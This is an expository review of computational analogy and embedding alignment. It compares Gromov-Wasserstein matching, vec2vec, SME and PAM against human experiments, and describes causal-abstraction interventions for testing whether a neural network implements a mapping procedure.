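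Roads and Love suggest that children could learn some words by aligning what they see with what they hear. In support, they found that the words children learn earliest form systems that are easier to align than random sets of the same size. But they measured the information available for alignment and did not test whether anyone could use it. They scored mappings whose accuracy they already knew, and left the search for a good mapping to future work. They also found "misleading mappings", which are wrong but score higher than the correct one, so a search that found the highest-scoring mapping would return a wrong one. The photographs also came with object labels, so the visual input was already divided into concepts, although embeddings computed from pixels also aligned fairly well with text.

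### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Research on translation produced a search method that works on thousands of items. English and Spanish word embeddings are trained separately, so the seventeenth number in an English vector is unrelated to the seventeenth in a Spanish one. Rotating all the Spanish vectors would change the distances between English and Spanish words but not the distances within either language. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance therefore compares only distances within each set. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used it to translate words without a dictionary.

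Their mapping matrix Γ is graded, and its rows and columns have fixed totals. They minimise

Σ ½[X(i, k) − Y(j, l)]² · Γ(i, j) · Γ(k, l)

over all words i and k in one language and j and l in the other. The procedure is almost PAM's loop. It uses the current Γ to give every possible pair of words a cost, which is low if the two words have similar similarities to words that Γ already pairs. It then replaces each entry of Γ with exp(−cost/λ), normalises the rows and columns, and repeats until Γ settles. The main difference is that 1/λ, which does the job of PAM's β, stays fixed.

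Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched 20,000 words per language and fitted a rotation to the result to cover the rest. The table compares their accuracy with that of a method that starts from 5,000 known translations:

| From English to | Gromov-Wasserstein, no translations | 5,000 known translations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| French | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Italian | 78.9% | 76.3% |
| German | 71.9% | 73.6% |
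| Russian | 45.1% | 51.7% |

These embeddings all came from Wikipedia, which covers similar subjects in each language. On a harder dataset, whose text collections were less alike, accuracy for English to Finnish was 6.8%. Rescaling the two tables to the same range raised it to 18.3%, while another method that also used no dictionary reached 33.5%.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) applies the method to judgements of how similar colours are, comparing people's judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An ordinary correlation between two sets of judgements requires the colours to be matched in advance, red with red. Unsupervised alignment is a stricter test because it has to find those matches from the similarities alone.

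### Matching embedding spaces without paired examples

Pictures and text are harder to align than two languages, because vision models and language models learn from different material. Schnaus and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings within each of ten categories, such as cat and truck, and searched for the best mapping between a vision model and a language model. With DINOv2, the best vision model, the mapping matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of pictures and 100% on another, compared with 10% expected from random matching.

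Schnaus and colleagues also found that the search method matters as much as the similarity tables. In one comparison of solvers on ten categories, the optimal mapping was 100% correct, and their own solver always found it. A standard Gromov-Wasserstein solver never did, and its mappings averaged 33.5% accuracy. Mappings that were only locally optimal were often little better than random ones. Accuracy fell with more categories, even though the researchers had selected subsets on which the two models agreed well, a choice that requires knowing the correct answers. This is compatible with Roads and Love's seemingly opposite finding because the two results measure different things. More concepts make the correct mapping easier to recognise by its score, but they also make it harder to find and add fine distinctions on which pictures and text may disagree.

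With text alone, the results are much stronger. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one text model's embeddings into another's without any text embedded by both. It converts each model's vectors into a shared space and back. It is trained to produce vectors that a second network can't easily distinguish from real ones, to return a vector to its starting point when translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. Only the last goal resembles matching two tables. On one pair of models, removing any one of the three reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

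Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per model, from questions and Wikipedia answers, and tested how often it identified the right vector among 8,192. Between models built on different underlying networks, it succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein matching scored about zero on the same pairs, even though it had both models' embeddings of the same texts. But vec2vec's training was unstable, since only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for one pair of unrelated models, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Accuracy also dropped on medical records, to between 1% and 60% for models with different underlying networks. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from zero to 72%.

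*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), a replication, is more reliable and closer to the original idea. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, calculates how similar the clusters are to one another, and matches the clusters across models by solving a quadratic assignment problem on the two 20 × 20 similarity tables. It repeats this 30 times with new clusters. Each text can then be described by its similarities to the matched clusters, which makes texts comparable across the two models. The method treats texts with similar descriptions as approximate pairs, fits a rotation to them, and refines the rotation through further rounds of matching.

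Dar reports 96% to 100% accuracy on all 20 translations from the main vec2vec experiment. Dar's method used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, Dar's method sometimes found a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy, but using 30 clusters made this rarer. So similarity tables contain enough information to align these models, and Gromov-Wasserstein matching probably failed on 8,192 separate texts because its search did not find the right match. However, both models' sentences came from the same dataset, so the same topics were likely to form clusters in each.

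Both studies cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of reality. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a version of it for one family of models. If two of these models learn from different kinds of data, and their training pairs observations of the same states of the world, their representations differ only by a rotation. A rotation leaves every similarity unchanged, so the two models' similarity tables would be identical.

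Real vision and language models are further apart. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) find that more capable language models still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but that this alignment remains well below that between two models of the same kind. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that agreement between pictures and text is nearly as good as it could be for broad categories, but not for the finer ordering of items within a category. The amount of agreement also depends on how it is measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses work that corrects the scores by comparing them with randomly paired inputs, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for how a model responds to different captions of the same scene changes which models rank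 highest.

### What a similarity table cannot distinguish

Some ambiguity will remain even with better models and better search, because similarity is symmetric and a table of similarities doesn't record which item fills which role. For "dog chases cat" and "boy chases girl", each table contains a single similarity, so both possible mappings fit equally well. A directed table, with 1 where the row's item chases the column's and 0 elsewhere, distinguishes the two mappings. The sum of squared differences between the two tables is 0 when the dog is paired with the boy, and (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 when it is paired with the girl.

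Larger sets can be ambiguous too. Suppose one table lists the distances between four named towns at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 4 along a road, and a second table lists the same distances without the names. Reversing the order of the towns leaves every distance unchanged, so 2 of the 24 mappings are perfect, and no algorithm can choose between them from the distances alone. If the last town were at kilometre 7, the six distances would all differ (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7), and only one mapping would be perfect. In the extreme case that Roads and Love describe, all concepts are equally similar and every mapping is as good as any other.

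Two items can have the same list of distances and still be distinguishable, though. Goldstone and Rogosky constructed five points, two of which, A and E, each lie 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the other four. ABSURDIST always distinguished them, because A's nearest neighbour is a different point from E's, and those neighbours have different lists of distances. Two items are interchangeable only if some reordering puts one in the other's place and leaves the whole table of distances unchanged. Real data rarely contain an exact symmetry, but when they are nearly symmetric, a little noise can make the wrong mapping score higher.

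Knowing one pair in advance can break a symmetry. In the example of the four towns, identifying any one town determines the other three. A known pair also helped ABSURDIST align noisy data. With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, it found 31% of the correspondences without a known pair. Fixing one in advance would have raised this to at most 35.6% if it had helped only that pair, but the actual improvement was far larger because each correct pair supports others. A third source of data also helps. When Roads and Love aligned text, images and audio together, fewer wrong mappings outscored the correct one, and the gain was largest for sets of only 10 concepts.

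*A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended ABSURDIST to directed relations of several types. Types add a great deal of information, but they also bring back the question of whether to compare, for example, one domain's table for *chase* with the other's table for *pursue*, which these models had avoided.

### Translation or analogy

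Goldstone and Rogosky say they did not intend ABSURDIST as a simulation of human analogy, and there are good reasons to call what it does translation. *Cat* and *Katze* name the same animal, and text and photographs describe the same world, so their similarity tables agree. The two sides of an analogy don't necessarily have matching tables. For example, the analogy between water and heat requires a beaker and a vial to correspond to hot coffee and an ice cube. The beaker and vial are very similar because they are containers of the same kind, but the coffee and ice cube are not similar. Like PAM, ABSURDIST also has no statement such as W3 to project onto the target.

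However, the method ignores the items' own properties and preserves only the relations among them, which is the central idea of structure-mapping theory. Goldstone and Rogosky allow that ABSURDIST could model human alignment when a person compares two parts of their own knowledge, and Indiana University's *Making Comparisons*, a page about Goldstone's research, lists analogical reasoning among the program's applications. People also align domains that have no items in common. In *Cross-domain semantic alignment*, Liu and Lupyan report that people match doctors with pianos and nurses with violins.

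In that example, similarity within each domain can't determine whether the doctor goes with the piano or the violin, because with two professions and two instruments, each table again holds a single number. People must be using something else, perhaps other professions and instruments, or some abstract dimension on which doctors and pianos both rank higher.

The objective would work for analogies if the tables contained the right relations. If one table held differences in pressure and the other differences in temperature, the objective would pair the beaker with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube. But whoever filled in those tables would already have decided that pressure corresponds to temperature.

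## Where identity and graded similarity make different predictions

SME and PAM differ in more than how they match relations, so a result that favours one model does not necessarily favour identity or graded similarity. Removing graded similarity from PAM makes the other differences easier to see.

### When PAM counts identical relations

Suppose two relations have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each word has exactly one partner and that α is 0, so resemblance between the words themselves counts for nothing. Write π(i) for the partner of word i. In the relational part of PAM's objective,

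Σ m(i, i′) · m(j, j′) · S(edge i→j, edge i′→j′)

every term is now 0 unless i′ is π(i) and j′ is π(j). That leaves

Σ S(edge i→j, edge π(i)→π(j))

which is the number of source relations that the mapping preserves.

For example, in the source, Ann teaches Ben, Ben teaches Cal, and Ann employs Cal. In the target, Dee teaches Eve, Eve teaches Flo, and Dee employs Flo. Pairing Ann with Dee, Ben with Eve and Cal with Flo preserves all three relations. Pairing Ann with Eve, Ben with Flo and Cal with Dee preserves only the relation between Ann and Ben, which matches Eve teaching Flo.

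SME ranks these mappings the same way. Under its current scoring, a match between two statements like these adds 5 units for itself and 8 × 5 = 40 for each of the two object pairs beneath it, or 85 in all. When no statement contains another, SME's score is also essentially a count of preserved relations.

PAM rescales similarities, which changes the scores. TEACHES occurs twice on each side, so each instance has two identical candidates and gets a similarity of 1/2 with each. EMPLOYS occurs once and keeps a similarity of 1, so preserving it counts as much as preserving two instances of TEACHES. The correct mapping now scores 2 and the wrong one 1/2. SME's closest counterpart to this rescaling is a list of what Forbus and colleagues call ubiquitous predicates, which are too common to suggest a match on their own.

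### What the count leaves out

PAM's edges can connect words but not other edges, so PAM cannot directly represent W3, the statement that the pressure difference causes the flow. One remedy would be to make every statement a node linked to whatever fills each of its roles. If PRESSURE, DIAMETER and TEMPERATURE all count as quantities, the pressure mapping preserves four links from the comparison of quantities and four from FLOW. The diameter mapping also preserves eight links, so the two mappings tie.

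SME breaks this tie by using W3, which the count leaves out because it includes only what both descriptions contain. If the heat description had a causal statement, the pressure mapping would score only 10 links to the diameter mapping's 9, since the link from CAUSE to FLOW is preserved in both mappings. SME would not match the two CAUSE statements at all in the diameter mapping, because their parts don't correspond.

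The objective also doesn't reward projecting W3 onto heat. These gaps remain even when all similarities are 0 or 1, so grading doesn't cause them. A graded model can represent nested statements, as LISA does.

### Harm, injure and heal

Under SME's default rule, *harm* matches *injure* no better than it matches *heal*. If one story describes a wolf harming a lamb and another describes a storm injuring a sailor, SME can't match these events until some other process redescribes both as, say, hurting. PAM can match them, but only indirectly, because it represents verbs as nodes and so compares *harm* with *injure* as words. But word embeddings can also give *harm* and *heal* similar vectors, because the two words occur in many of the same contexts.

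People can see that harming and injuring are alike, but it is less clear how. If they recode both relations as a shared abstraction, as Gentner and Forbus propose, matching different relations should take an extra step, after which the relations should either match or not. If people compare relations by degree, their preference for a match should weaken gradually as the relations grow less similar. No one seems to have tested people and both kinds of model on the same stories while varying only how similar the relations are.

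Some indirect evidence favours graded similarity. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which BART's vectors predicted how similar people rated two relations to be and which relations produced similar brain activity during analogical reasoning. Word-vector differences did not account for either result. But rating how similar two relations are doesn't require a mapping, so people might judge similarity by degree and still use a stricter rule to find correspondences.

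Spellman and Holyoak's 1996 stories are a better test. The country Barebrute belongs to an economic alliance and a military one. On another planet, Hungerall belongs to a similar economic alliance and Millpower to a similar military one, so Barebrute has two equally good matches. About half of the control group gave both. Stressing economic factors, or Hungerall itself, made people favour Hungerall, and stressing military factors, or Millpower itself, made them favour Millpower. The military emphasis had the larger effect.

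Lu and colleagues simulated this by giving the emphasised relations up to 10% more weight, with equal increases for the two alliances. Every country had the embedding of the word *country*. PAM also shifted more in the military condition, because *economic* is fairly similar to *rich*, *poor*, *strong* and *weak*, which were also in the stories, while *military* is more distinctive. The asymmetry disappeared when they removed the similarities between words.

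An identity rule does not predict this asymmetry, because the economic and military alliances have the same structure. The asymmetry is the clearest case here of graded meaning predicting something that structure alone does not. However, it comes from one set of stories, and the similarities responsible for it are between words, not relation vectors.

### Look-alikes in different roles

In 1993 Arthur Markman and Gentner tested what people do when an object's look-alike fills a different role. Participants saw two scenes, with one object highlighted in the first, and chose the object in the second that went with it. They could choose the look-alike or the object with the same role.

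Both answers are possible in SME, which now matches attributes as well as relations. A shared attribute adds 5 units for itself and 40 for its object, a total of 45. A shared relation adds 85, so two shared attributes outweigh it. But if the relation belongs to a causal statement that also matches, the relation match rises to 5 + 8 × 5 = 45 and adds 360 to each of its two object pairs. With 5 for the causal match, the total is 770, without counting the other event in the causal statement, and it would take 18 shared attributes to outweigh it.

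SME therefore predicts that people are more likely to choose the look-alike when the objects are detailed, and the relational match when the shared relations are richer. The human results fit this prediction. Forbus and colleagues report that people find such comparisons difficult but generally settle on the relational answer. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that relations have more influence when the objects are sparse, when the situations share more relations, and when people have more time.

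PAM can give either answer, depending on α. But cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so two identical stick figures score 1 and so do two identical detailed portraits. Lu and colleagues suggest that such factors work by changing α, but this explanation describes the results without predicting them. SME does better here because it counts shared attributes, not because it requires identical relations. A model with graded relations could count shared attributes too.

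### The same events with different causes

In a base story, a farmer lends a neighbour a ladder, and in return the neighbour mends the farmer's fence. In one target story, a baker lends a tailor a van, and in return the tailor mends the baker's coat. In another, the tailor mends the coat first, and the baker lends the van in return. Both targets contain the same events, but the second reverses the causal relation. SME pairs the same people and objects with the base in both targets but scores the first higher because its causal statement also matches. PAM would treat the targets alike if its graphs contained only the links within each event. Adding a one-way link from the cause to the effect would let it distinguish them.

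Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus studied this kind of difference in 1993. According to Forbus and colleagues' summary, people prefer matches that share higher-order relations to otherwise identical matches that don't, and judge matches with larger shared systems to be sounder. But people are often reminded of stories that are only superficially similar, which they reject on reflection.

PAM uses a single score for both retrieval and evaluation, the value of its objective at the mapping it finds. For shorter versions of the stories about the tumour, PAM paired the core concepts correctly whether the source story was about the surgeon or the general. The surgeon's story scored 2.216 and the general's 1.665, which agrees with Keane's finding that people recall the surgeon's story much more often. But the same score can't explain why a person recalls a story and then rejects it, unless α is lower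 during evaluation than during retrieval. Lu and colleagues did not simulate the 1993 stories, so there is no direct comparison with SME.

Another problem with SME's preference for connected systems is that it ignores what the connecting relation means. Lassaline (1996) told people about invented animals with properties such as dry flaky skin or attacks of paranoia. Two animals shared one property, the first also had another, and people judged how likely the second animal was to have it too. They thought it more likely when told that the shared property caused the other in the first animal. A relation unconnected to the inference didn't make them think it more likely. Forbus and colleagues report that SME reproduces both results.

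But Lu and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that relations such as *happens before*, which can connect statements just as *cause* does, do not support inferences in the same way. SME's scoring does not explain this difference, because it would give the two relations the same structural score. Clement and Gentner's experiments could not exclude the narrower rule that people favour causes rather than connected systems in general, and this finding supports that rule.

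### The same order with different meanings

In 2022 the research group behind PAM extended its triplet experiment to test whether logical form determines how well people map. Besides category triplets such as weapon : gun : rifle, it used ordered ones such as second : minute : hour and causal ones such as lightning : fire : smoke. All three types have the same form, because if the relation holds from the first word to the second and from the second to the third, it also holds from the first to the third. Given these relations as symbols, SME would find one best mapping for every type. The 534 participants did not find the types equally easy:

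| Proportion of triplets fully correct | Category | Order | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| BART vectors, exhaustive search | 0.75 | 0.52 | not above chance |
| BART vectors, PAM | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Chance is 0.17. The researchers concluded that mapping depends on the meaning of the relations, not just their form. That conclusion is too strong as an objection to identity matching, because the problems never stated the relations. Under any theory, a person who didn't notice that exercise leads to fitness and fitness to health could not map that triplet. The case against a purely formal account would be much stronger if people saw sentences such as "lightning causes fire" and the differences remained.

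The errors also differed by type of triplet. With ordered triplets, people were most accurate on the middle word. This suggests they often reversed the order, since the middle word stays in place when the ends swap. With category and causal triplets, they were most accurate on the first word.

The vector models did not predict the overall pattern either. People did best on order, while both models in the table did best on categories. PAM also did worse than the exhaustive search on the new category and order triplets, although it had beaten the same kind of search in the original experiment.

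### Pictures

Visual analogies test general mapping against networks trained on one task. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ichien and colleagues as evidence that such networks perform much worse than people when the content differs even modestly from the training problems. This favours a general comparison process but doesn't show whether that process needs identical relations. SME and visiPAM have been run on different material, so comparing them directly would require running both on the same pictures, with the same parts marked.

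### Whether identity keeps out nonsense

Gentner and Margman (2005) describe a "dismaying lack of agreement" about whether matching relations must be alike in meaning or the two structures need only have the same shape. An earlier program, IAM, requires only the same shape, so it can match "Fido eats Kibbles" with "John loves New York". Forbus and colleagues call this analogy unnatural, and tiered identicality prevents it.

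People can match by structure alone when they have to, as six of eight students did in Holyoak and Thagard's boys-and-dogs problem. The requirement that relations be identical is therefore more plausible as a rule about which comparisons come naturally than as a limit on what people can work out.

Graded similarity could also exclude nonsense by giving unrelated relations a score near zero, but PAM's rescaling largely removes this protection. PAM divides similarities by their total, so 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, as do 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A relation with no good match can therefore have as much influence as one with an excellent match. PAM's score can still identify good analogies, because each element in a good analogy tends to have one distinctive partner. For 17 of Turney's 20 targets, PAM gave the intended source the highest score of all 20 sources, and the sources it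 ranked highest for the other three were reasonable. But PAM would need a minimum similarity, and the option of leaving words unmatched, to reject a nonsensical comparison outright.

A graded model can produce well-defined inferences without requiring identical relations, because it can also enforce the one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity. But if it matches *harm* in the source to *injure* in the target, an inference that mentions harming could use either word. Requiring identical relations avoids this choice, because the matched relations are the same in the source and the target.

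The tailorability objection is that requiring identical relations excludes very little if the encoder can choose words after seeing both analogs. The encoder can judge two relations to be similar and then describe them with the same word. The requirement constrains the mapping only when the descriptions are chosen independently of the comparison.

Forbus and colleagues have data on this from five tasks in which other programs or another institution supplied the descriptions. SME proposed an average of 32% of the possible matches in geometric analogies and 30% in a visual odd-one-out task, but only 2% to 4% for physics problems, thermodynamics problems and moral decisions. So the identity requirement and the rule that objects match only through the statements they occur in together excluded most pairs, even when nobody had chosen the words to suit the comparison. But only the moral decisions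 involved stories from different domains. The objection remains strong for distant analogies like the one between water and heat, where two independent descriptions are least likely to share a word.

Vectors also depend on people's choices, since people chose the relations that BART learned. A fair test would fix the descriptions, the vocabulary and the training before anyone saw the test pairs. A model that requires identical relations should then miss good analogies when the two descriptions use different words, while a model that uses graded similarity should accept some bad ones, such as matching harming with healing.

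### Using both

Several systems combine the approaches, including MAC/FAC and the version of SME that uses embeddings in its score. Lu and colleagues suggest another combination, in which PAM would quickly produce a rough mapping and estimate its quality. If the result looked promising, a second process would use explicit statements to work out the details and draw inferences. This would address PAM's main limitation, but it remains a proposal.

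They also give a reason people might need both kinds of representation. Some relations, which philosophers call internal, follow from what the related things are. For example, anyone who knows the words "pansy" and "flower" can tell that a pansy is a type of flower. Other relations, such as one animal chasing another, are external because they depend on what happened. A vector computed from two word meanings suits internal relations, but a record of who chased whom has to come from the event.

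Even the relation *same*, on which identity matching depends, may be graded. Carstensen and Frank (2021), in *Do graded representations support abstract thought?*, review experiments in which animals and children judged whether things were the same or different. The results seem contradictory, with surprising successes and puzzling failures. This inconsistency is hard to explain if every animal or child that succeeds has a symbol for *same*. Carstensen and Frank suggest that graded representations support these judgements.

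Graded judgements of sameness don't rule out symbols elsewhere in the same mind. A person might use a rule for some comparisons and a sense of likeness for others. Two identical shapes can't show which one the person is using, because they satisfy the rule and are also as similar as they can be. Shapes that almost match are more informative, because a strict rule treats a slight but visible difference like a large one, while a graded process should make more errors as the difference shrinks.

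## What it would take to show that a network implements a mapping procedure

Designers don't build a mapping step into a network trained end to end, so the claim that the network has learned one is a hypothesis. Testing it requires a definition of "mapping step" under which the claim could be false.

Under a workable definition, a network implements a mapping procedure if, while processing two analogs, it forms internal states that record which elements correspond, arrives at those states by comparing the relations in the two analogs, and uses the states to produce its answer. A network doesn't meet this definition if it recalls a familiar comparison from its training text or pairs words because their meanings are similar.

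A subtler alternative to a mapping procedure is to label the elements of each analog separately. A network might label the beaker "where the flow starts" when it reads about water, and give the coffee the same label when it reads about heat. It would then get the right answer by looking for the matching label. This resembles re-representation followed by an easy match, and some theorists might call it mapping. But each label depends on one analog alone, whereas in SME an element's partner depends on everything else that matches.

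Five tests follow from the definition:

| Test | What a mapping procedure predicts | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Some state differs between beaker–coffee and beaker–ice cube | The network goes from text to answer without recording correspondences |
| Competition | Strengthening beaker–coffee weakens vial–coffee | Each element finds its best match independently |
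| Roles | Changing "dog chases cat" to "cat chases dog" swaps their partners | The network matches words and ignores who does what |
| Transfer | The procedure works with invented names and with larger or differently arranged systems | The network has memorised examples or a fixed template |
| Causal intervention | Changing a recorded correspondence changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | The recorded correspondence is a by-product |

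The competition need not be strict. About half of Spellman and Holyoak's control group gave the country Barebrute two partners, so a network that sometimes does the same is no less humanlike. Role sensitivity and transfer are the easiest to test because they require only the network's answers, but a network that uses separate labelling could pass both tests.

### What four-term analogies leave out

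The format of a four-term analogy, such as "mask is to face as alias is to what?", already determines which terms correspond, so the problem can't show competition between rival correspondences.

These problems require the solver to work out relations that SME takes as given, such as how a mask is related to a face. Lu and colleagues call this the "eduction of relations", Charles Spearman's term from 1923. After that, the solver only has to judge whether two relations are similar, and subtracting word vectors is sometimes enough for that.

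The scoring can make the problem easier still. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 each problem with every answer option in turn, and counted the option the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. If the wrong options have little to do with *alias*, the model can pick the right one just by associating *alias* with *name*. Wrong options that are also strongly associated with the word prevent this. For example, *adore* is strongly associated with *love* but doesn't complete "hot is to cold as love is to what?" But even a problem with well-chosen options tests relations rather than mapping.

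Shuffling restores a small mapping problem. If the solver gets *mask* and *face* on one side and *name* and *alias* in random order on the other, there are two possible mappings. Lu and colleagues used triplets, which have six.

### The argument from attention

Webb and colleagues also offered a reason to think that language models might be suited to analogy. It concerns the transformer, the type of network on which these models are built. A transformer has a vector for each position in the text (a word or part of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Each position computes three further vectors from its own: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The weight that position i gives to position j is

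w(i, j) = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₗ / √d)

where d is the length of a key and the sum covers all positions that i can attend to. Position i then receives the average of the values, weighted by w.

The argument has four premises:

1. Attention computes the similarity of every pair of vectors in its input.
2. Pairwise similarity is the main constraint on mapping in cognitive models, as identity in the older symbolic ones and as graded similarity in more recent ones.
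3. Attention finds a position by its key but passes on its value. One vector thus serves to refer to another, which is arguably a form of variable binding (linking a role to whatever fills it).
4. Cognitive scientists have long held that variable binding lets people apply abstract roles to new things.

Webb and colleagues conclude that these features may make transformers better equipped than other networks to solve analogies without training on them. They say it is unclear whether GPT-3 performs a mapping, and they allow that its intelligence may be fundamentally different from human intelligence.

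The first premise holds only in a loose sense of "similarity". Queries and keys come from different learned transformations, so the score between the query for *dog* and the key for *cat* need not equal the score between the query for *cat* and the key for *dog*, and two very different words can have a high score. Attention scores measure whatever kind of relevance was useful in training. The third premise describes only a possibility. A key could represent the role of chaser and its value the dog, so that a query for the chaser would retrieve the dog, but nothing in the architecture forces keys to represent roles. Every transformer has attention, keys and values, even one with random weights that can't solve any analogy. The argument can therefore help explain why a transformer might learn to map, but it can't show that a particular transformer has done so.

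A comparison with PAM also shows how much of a mapping procedure a single attention step lacks:

| | One attention step | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The vectors at two positions | Two words, and also the relation between two source words with the relation between two target words |
| Comparisons for ten words per analog | At most 400, between words | 8,100 between relations |
| What it normalises | Each row of weights | Rows and columns |
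| Repetition | None | 500 passes |

Attention normalises weights in only one direction, so the containers don't compete for the same match. Suppose the beaker gives a weight of 0.8 to the coffee and 0.2 to the ice cube, while the vial gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each row adds up to 1, which is all attention requires, and both containers give the coffee the larger weight. If the columns must add up to 1 as well, alternately rescaling columns and rows leads to 0.62 for beaker–coffee and 0.62 for vial–ice cube. The vial's larger weight is now on the ice cube because the beaker gave more weight to the coffee than the vial did. Attention in models like GPT-3 is also asymmetric. Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so words in the second analog can attend to the first, but not the other way round.

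Several layers could in principle supply what one step lacks. Early layers could add to the vector for the coffee that it is hotter than the ice cube and that heat flows out of it, and do the same for a later mention of the beaker. Comparing these two vectors would then compare relations, even though attention still compares one position with another. Competition could work through the order of the text. By the time the model processes *ice cube*, the vector for *coffee* may already record its match with the beaker, and a later layer could use this to favour matching the ice cube with the vial. Each layer could also serve as one pass of a loop. In the example of weapon, gun and rifle, the correct pairs rose above 0.9 within four passes, so the number of layers isn't an obvious obstacle. Lu and colleagues believe that a neural network could carry out their mapping model. But training may not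 lead a network to do so, so this possibility isn't evidence of a learned procedure.

### Information that is present and information that does something

One way to look for correspondences inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal vectors. If a probe can predict from these vectors whether the beaker corresponds to the coffee or the ice cube, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it.

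If a network had a unit that recorded the correct correspondence but had no outgoing connections, a probe could read the unit perfectly, yet deleting it wouldn't change the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network of this kind in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to show that probes can't establish causal roles. A flexible probe can also compute the correspondence itself. If the network's vectors record which container has the higher pressure and, separately, which object is hotter, the probe can combine the two facts into a correspondence that the network never computed.

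*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) draws on a philosophical account with three conditions for a state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The last condition suggests a check on the network's errors. When the network wrongly matches the beaker with the ice cube, the supposed correspondence state should contain that wrong pair. If it contains the right pair, the answer must have come from somewhere else.

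### Swapping a correspondence between water and heat

Changing the network's state and observing the effect overcomes the weakness of probes. Coffee is usually hot, so a good experiment would replace the coffee and the ice cube with two metal blocks, K and L, whose relative temperatures the network could not have learned in training. The original prompt states that the beaker has a higher pressure than the vial and that K is hotter than L. When asked which block corresponds to the beaker, the network should answer K.

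The experimenter then runs the network on a second prompt, the donor, copies the suspected correspondence state from that run into the original run, and lets the network continue. The answer should depend on what the copied state records:

| Donor prompt | If the state records the correspondence | If it records only which block is hotter | If it records only which container has the higher pressure |
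|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker higher, L hotter | L | L | K |
| Vial higher, K hotter | L | K | L |
| Vial higher, L hotter | K | L | L |

The last row is the most informative. Both facts differ from those in the original prompt, but the beaker still corresponds to K, because the beaker now has the lower pressure and K is the cooler block. Copying a correspondence should therefore not change the answer.

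A state that recorded both facts side by side would pass all three rows, though, and that is just what separate labelling would produce. A different question exposes it. After copying from the last donor, the experimenter asks which block is hotter. If the copied state contains the two facts, the answer should change to L. If it contains only the correspondence, the answer should remain K, as the original prompt says. (This requires copying before the question appears. A network that computes correspondences only when someone asks for them would need a later intervention.)

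After copying from the first donor, the experimenter can also ask about the vial, which should now correspond to K. If the network answers L for both the vial and the beaker, the intervention has probably just made it more likely to say "L". To test whether correspondences compete, the experimenter would change only the beaker's correspondence, early enough for later layers to respond, and check whether the vial's correspondence changes from L without being edited directly.

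### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general method. The researcher writes down an algorithm, proposes which internal state of the network corresponds to each variable, and tests the proposal by swapping states between runs. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. For the input 1, 2, 3, the answer is 6. If the state that supposedly contains the first sum is replaced with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6, the answer should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that is also correct about the effects of interventions. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted result, called interchange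 intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a protection against "just-so" stories about what happens inside a network.

The result depends on which part of the network's activity is swapped between runs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that computes "p and q" without error. It has two hidden units and answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. When p = 0 and q = 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94. When p = q = 1, the first unit is 0.60. If that unit held the value of p, copying 0.60 into the first run should change the answer to "true", but the sum is only 1.54. The network does represent p separately, but along a direction that involves both units, because its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping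 the value along that direction gives the correct answer every time.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible. They applied it to a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of items share a relation, (w = x) = (y = z). This has the same form as the water and heat problem, in which the beaker goes with K if the two differences are in the same direction. After swaps, the network's output matched that of the algorithm "compare each pair, then compare the results" 100% of the time, and the states for "same" and "different" could not be broken down into states for the individual items. A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one word entails another (as *dog* entails *mammal*) also scored 100%, but its apparent state for entailment was two word identities stored together, so a perfect score does not by itself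 show that a network represents the relation.

### Alignments that fit too much

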